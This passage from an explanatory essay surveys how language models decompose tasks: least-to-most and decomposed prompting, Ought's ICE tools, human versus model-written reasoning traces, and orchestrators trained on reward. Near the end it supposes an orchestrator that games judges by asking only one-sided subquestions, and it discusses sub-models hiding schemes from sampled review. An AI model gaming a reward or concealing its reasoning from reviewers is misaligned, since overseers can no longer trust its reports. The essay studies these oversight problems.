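Companies can also buy the results of work without recording how people did it. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* mentions reports from January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real presentations, spreadsheets and other work from previous jobs, after removing anything confidential. A finished spreadsheet can be an example of a good answer, but it doesn't show which figures its maker checked or what they tried first.

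## Pretrained models that need few or no human traces

GPT-3 had already learned English from ordinary text, along with a good deal about how people set out questions, plans and solutions, so it needed examples only to learn the worker's job. In few-shot prompting, a person writes a few of these examples into the prompt, the text the model reads before answering. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so nobody has to train the model further or collect a dataset. By 2022, a couple of dozen human-written examples were enough for some tasks, much as Stuhlmüller had hoped.

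### Twenty-two examples

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 solve problems in two stages. First, they gave the model examples of splitting a problem, followed by the new problem, and it listed the subproblems. Then they gave it examples of solving problems, any subproblems it had already answered, and the next one to answer. The model repeats the second stage until it answers the original problem.

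One of their tasks was to join the last letters of a list of words. For "gratified, contract, fortitude, blew", the method works like this:

1. The model lists "gratified", then "gratified, contract", and so on up to all four words.
2. It answers "gratified, contract" with "dt".
3. With that answer in its prompt, it adds the last letter of "fortitude" to get "dte".
4. With both answers in its prompt, it should add a "w" to get "dtew".

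In the experiment, the model dropped the "w" and answered "dte". In most of its errors on this task, it lost or repeated a letter. The prompts contained only two examples of splitting and two of solving, all with lists of two or three words.

| Words in the list | Examples with answers only | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
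| 12 | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Chain-of-thought examples work through each list from scratch. Using eight of those examples instead of two raised the score on twelve-word lists only to 38.4%. The least-to-most scores are roughly what we would expect if the model added each letter correctly 97% or 98% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3 on SCAN, where a model must turn commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions, in this case one jump and three looks. They wrote 8 examples of splitting long commands and 14 of translating commands into actions. With both sets, GPT-3 translated 99.7% of the test commands correctly, compared with 16.2% with only the 14 translations. Earlier systems that did as well had trained on more than 15,000 examples and relied on components designed for this kind of problem.

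However, Zhou and colleagues chose the translations among the 22 examples to cover everything the commands could mean, much as Elkins's two expressions apparently covered all the rules of the lambda calculus. The result also depended on the model. With the same prompts, two other versions of GPT-3 scored 76.0% and 60.7%. The number of examples a worker model needs therefore depends on what it learned beforehand.

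The gains were smaller on problems that were harder to split up. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the prompt contained a single example with two steps. GPT-3 solved 62.4% of the problems, compared with 60.9% for chain-of-thought prompting. On problems with five or more steps, it solved 45.2%, compared with 39.1%. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve nearly all the problems it had failed if a person wrote the decomposition for it, so its failures came mostly from not working out what the steps were.

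The examples also didn't carry over well from one subject to another. Zhou and colleagues reported that examples of splitting word problems don't teach a model to split a question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. A person would have to write new examples. A comparison of two transit plans might need separate sets of examples for costs, passenger forecasts and fairness.

### A prompt in the form of a trace

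Least-to-most prompting fixes the list of subproblems before the model has any answers, as BREAK's workers did. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, had the model choose each subquestion after reading the answers so far. Each example in their prompt has the form

(Q, (f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ)).

This is very close to the form in which Christiano and colleagues stored traces for H′. The main addition is fᵢ, which names the part of the system that should answer Qᵢ. The last answer, Aₖ, is also the answer to Q. For example, to join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan" with a space, the model produces these steps:

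| Part of the system | Subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Splitter | What are the words in "Jack Ryan"? | Jack, Ryan |
| Letter finder | What is the first letter of each word? | J, R |
| Joiner | Join these letters with a space | J R |

Each part can be another call to the model, with its own examples and only its own subquestion to answer, or an ordinary program such as a search engine. When GPT-3 had trouble finding the letter at a given position in a word, Khot and colleagues split that task too. One call listed the letters with their positions, and another picked out the right one. To reverse a long list, the model called itself on each half until the lists were short enough to reverse directly.

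On the letter task, this did better than a chain-of-thought prompt that spelled out the same procedure in full, so the gain came at least partly from giving each step its own call and examples. This supports Ought's idea of isolated workspaces, although Ought wanted isolation mainly for the sake of the record.

Khot and colleagues saw an advantage in not needing specialised training data, which might not exist for every kind of subtask. Their prompts still contained traces, but a researcher could write these in an afternoon and revise them after seeing the results. A mistake in a prompt is also much easier to fix than an error a model has learned from thousands of recordings.

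### Ought's tools for finding the step that failed

In August 2022, Ought held a public question-and-answer session about its work on Elicit. Ought said its approach was built on reasoning steps that people would endorse, but it now expected language models to carry out those steps. It said models were "barely capable enough to be acceptable stand-ins for crowd workers".

One reason Ought gave for moving away from its earlier experiments with participants was that choosing a task had been about as hard as choosing a method. When people failed to answer SAT questions or judge claims about film reviews, Ought couldn't easily tell whether decomposition had failed or the task had been a poor test of it. Researchers who used Elicit brought real questions, such as whether a medical study was double-blind. A system could split that into whether the participants knew which treatment they were getting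 and whether the researchers knew. After further splitting, a model would only have to decide whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo.

The following month, Ought released a Python library and a tutorial for building such systems. The library, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), is for writing and debugging programs that make many calls to a language model. The tutorial, the Factored Cognition Primer, explains how to write these programs. ICE records the input and output of each call and displays the calls as a tree in a web browser. These records contain much of what Ought had once hoped to collect from people, but a model produces them, and developers read them to find out what went wrong.

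*Iterated Decomposition* describes how Ought used ICE to improve Elicit:

1. Write a simple decomposition.
2. Run it on questions with known answers.
3. Score the results.
4. Use the recorded calls to find the steps that failed.
5. Split those steps further, change their prompts or give them more information, then run everything again.

The researchers started with Elicit's existing method, which ranked a paper's paragraphs and had GPT-3 answer from the top one.

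| Question about a paper | Number of test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group stick to its treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing research | 100 | 38% | 69% |

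The placebo task shows how the repairs worked. The original method had missed a placebo in 14 trials, each time because the first step hadn't found the passage that described it most clearly. The researchers wrote a new decomposition based on how they would answer the question themselves. It looked for a placebo among the groups in the trial and also asked about each paragraph separately. The records in ICE showed that nearly all the improvement came from asking about each paragraph. Whenever the branch that checked the trial's groups identified a placebo group, it also decided that participants might have known which group they were in, so it returned "unclear". Without a record of each step, the researchers could easily have credited the whole method.

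A simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same question, so the 98% score is weak evidence of performance on hard problems. The program described only 10% of the placebos correctly, compared with 65% for the decomposition.

On the question about sticking to treatment, the original method overlooked information in 51 cases, always because it chose the wrong paragraph. Training a small model to choose paragraphs took at most a few hours of expert labelling and raised accuracy on that step from 72% to 94%. But the researchers also found a competitive method that needed almost no labelled data. They measured how likely GPT-3 was to reply that the answer wasn't in a given paragraph, and kept the paragraphs for which this reply was unlikely. This raised the final score from 53% to 61%. Adding a few examples of experts' answers to the prompt then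 raised it to 70%, often by showing the model how much detail to include.

The final scores for the three questions about experiments and groups come from the version that scored best of seven on the test items, so they may be slightly inflated. The same version also came first of four on the language-processing papers, which the researchers hadn't designed it for.

People still did much of the work. Two paid workers drafted each medical answer used for scoring, and someone at Ought reviewed the drafts and often changed them substantially. Developers then diagnosed the errors and redesigned the steps. Nobody had to provide thousands of traces, but the method assumed that the developers always had the right answer, which they would not have when judging the steps of a transit plan.

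### Human-written and model-written reasoning

Even if models can produce their own traces, human traces might be better for training. The most direct comparison, *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025), uses written solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers asked people who had competed in mathematics to solve 50 problems and explain their thinking in detail. They also collected solutions to the same problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They then trained copies of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, on different sets of solutions and tested each copy on 256 competition problems, with 64 attempts per problem.

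| Solutions used for training | Number | Average accuracy of one attempt | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From QwQ | 20 | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| From QwQ | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| From QwQ, all with wrong final answers | 50 | 21.2% | 33.6% |
| From an ordinary model without this training | 4,953 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Written by people, four versions | 50 | 3.9% to 5.5% | 10.9% to 15.2% |
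| Written by people, then edited by a model | 50 | 7.8% to 10.0% | 15.6% to 18.0% |

For comparison, a larger mathematics model with no further training scored 11.7% on one attempt and 16.1% with the majority answer.

The advantage of model-written solutions depended on the model. Nearly 5,000 solutions from an ordinary model, all with correct answers, helped Qwen much less than 20 from QwQ. Qwen apparently learned a way of working from QwQ's solutions, such as trying an idea, checking it and going back. It learned this equally well when the final answers were wrong. Removing QwQ's ten most common stock phrases, such as "but wait", also made little difference.

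The writers revised their solutions three times, first adding labelled stages that included mistakes and second attempts, then adding simple special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. None of these changes helped. Du and colleagues suspect that differences in style between the writers made the small dataset hard to learn from. The improvement after a model edited the solutions fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by having one person write all 50. They still hope that carefully prepared human data could work.

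Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write up a solution after finding it, so they often state conclusions before the steps that led to them. Even the final version was a reconstruction, so the experiment tested people's accounts of their reasoning instead of recordings of it. The solutions also came from people who worked on whole problems, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well a model would learn from isolated workers choosing subquestions.

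Later work also found that human solutions can be poor training data, and tested the reason more directly. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of human solutions, rather than 50, from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Two small models trained on these solutions reached best scores of 17% and 19%, while both reached 23% when trained on solutions from a stronger model. Training on model-written solutions with wrong final answers also gave better scores than training on the human ones.

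Chandra and colleagues argue that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own output. At the start of training, the models assigned lower probability to the human solutions, and paraphrasing those solutions with another model improved the results. Correctness still mattered, especially on a harder task, combining given numbers to reach a target. On that task, three models scored between 16% and 21% after training on solutions with wrong answers, compared with 34% to 38% after training on solutions with right answers.

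*Hint Tuning* (2026) supports the same explanation, since a model learned better from its own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions could solve problems its base model couldn't, while models trained with reinforcement learning stayed within the base model's limits. A useful trace seems to need to show the model something it doesn't already do, in a form it can easily learn.

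These studies measure how many problems a model gets right. A team that records workers so that the model learns to reason in ways people would endorse could reasonably accept a lower score, though probably not as low as 4%. Having a model paraphrase the human traces might be a compromise, provided someone checks that the paraphrases keep the same steps.

### Learning to delegate from reward

By 2025, researchers were also training models to divide up work without any human decompositions. In their terms, the model that divides the work is an orchestrator, and the models that receive the parts are sub-agents.

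The arrangement often resembles Ought's design from 2018. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator gives each new sub-agent a goal, selected background, a set of tools and a budget. After the sub-agent returns its result, the orchestrator either delegates something else or gives the final answer. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator can also choose each sub-agent's model and do some of the work itself.

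What differs is how the orchestrator learns. *AOrchestra* describes balancing the success of the task against its cost, with a weight λ on cost. In the simplest version, the orchestrator tries to maximise

success − λ × cost.

Suppose a direct answer is right 70% of the time and takes one call, while splitting the question is right 95% of the time and takes five. If λ is 0.05, the direct answer scores 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 and splitting scores 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so the orchestrator should learn to split. If λ is 0.1, the scores are 0.60 and 0.45, and it should learn to answer directly. The scores don't depend on what a person would have done in that workspace.

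A single reward at the end doesn't show which of the orchestrator's decisions were good. Researchers have tried several ways to deal with this:

- Puppeteer, a 2025 system described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), trains a second network to score each decision about which sub-agent goes next. Only the orchestrator learns, so the skills of the sub-agents limit how much the system can improve.
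- *E³-Orch* (2026) tries different decisions from the same point and compares how they turn out. It rewards good results, low cost and plans that the system can actually carry out.
- *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* uses feedback from each sub-agent when it finishes, which may be long before the whole task ends.

Other systems start by copying another model. In *Uno-Orchestra* (2026), a checking program filters a stronger model's decisions about whether to answer a problem or split it, and the system trains on the filtered decisions. It then uses reinforcement learning on the problems that are still hard.

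Jha, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-32B*, trained Qwen2.5-32B to split tasks into steps and state which steps depend on which. They generated 5 million training examples by having a DeepSeek model work through multi-step tasks, about 60 times the number of human decompositions in BREAK. Later, the trained model attempted tasks itself and the stronger model corrected its failures. This is similar to DAgger, but with a model as the demonstrator.

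The reported gains are hard to interpret. In its standard mode, the model scored 75.6% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, up from 71.5% for the original Qwen model, but its score on MATH fell from 82.3% to 78.9%. Its best MATH score, 91.8%, used a majority vote over 32 attempts, while the models in the comparison made only one. Jha and colleagues ran these tests on their own model, and the scores don't isolate how well it learned to split tasks. The team used five million examples, but these results don't show that learning to delegate requires that many.

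Rewards can sometimes improve the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) trained models on rule-generated questions that required combining several invented facts. The models' intermediate answers became correct more often during training, although no person had written any steps for them to copy. This is encouraging for questions where getting an intermediate fact right is the best way to reach the answer, but many questions aren't like that. Chandra and colleagues also warn that a correct final answer doesn't reliably show that the reasoning was sound.

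### Endorsing steps that nobody wrote

Few-shot prompting already weakens Ought's safety argument, which relied on people endorsing every step. Someone who writes 22 examples has endorsed only those examples, and how the model handles the next question depends mostly on its earlier training. An orchestrator trained on reward may never have seen a human example of any decision it makes.

Suppose judges score reports comparing two transit plans and prefer reports whose parts all agree. An orchestrator could learn to ask one sub-agent why the first plan is cheaper and another why its passengers would be happier. Each sub-agent would answer a clear question and the report would read well, but the orchestrator would never have asked whether the second plan might be better. *E³-Orch*'s reward for complete plans wouldn't prevent this, because it depends only on whether the orchestrator's plan is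 well formed and possible to carry out.

People can, however, endorse a step they didn't write. *Iterated Decomposition* defines process supervision to include both imitating human steps and rewarding steps that people endorse. Human traces don't guarantee that people would endorse the steps in them, since a reviewer with plenty of time could reject a leading question that a hurried worker asked.

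This works only if the step the reviewer sees is the one that produced the result. When a model writes its reasoning and then its answer in a single call, the answer may not depend on the reasoning. *Iterated Decomposition* notes that separate calls can rule this out. If the second call receives only the output of the first, and has no other way to solve the task, that output must have contributed to the answer. QwQ's long solutions lack this guarantee, even though they look like detailed records of thinking.

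Each model call is still opaque. One reader asked Ought what would stop the models doing the individual steps from being misaligned. Ought answered that smaller models would be less likely to hide a scheme and narrow tasks are easier to test thoroughly.

Reviewing steps also takes a lot of work. According to *Iterated Decomposition*, a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on each step made a model's reasoning on word problems more correct, but required more human labels than feedback on final answers. In a large tree, people could check only a sample. If one step in a thousand is unacceptable, a tree with 1,111,111 workspaces contains about 1,100 bad steps, and a reviewer who checks 1,000 at random has a 37% chance of finding none. Checking 3,000 reduces that chance to 5% but takes 100 hours at two minutes each. Ought expected models to take over most of this checking too,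 and hoped that people could still understand how a problem was solved if they chose to look.

Omissions are harder to catch than mistakes, because a reviewer can see the subquestions the model generated but has to think of any that are missing. Reviewers could write their own subquestions before looking at the model's, but then the project would be collecting human decompositions again.
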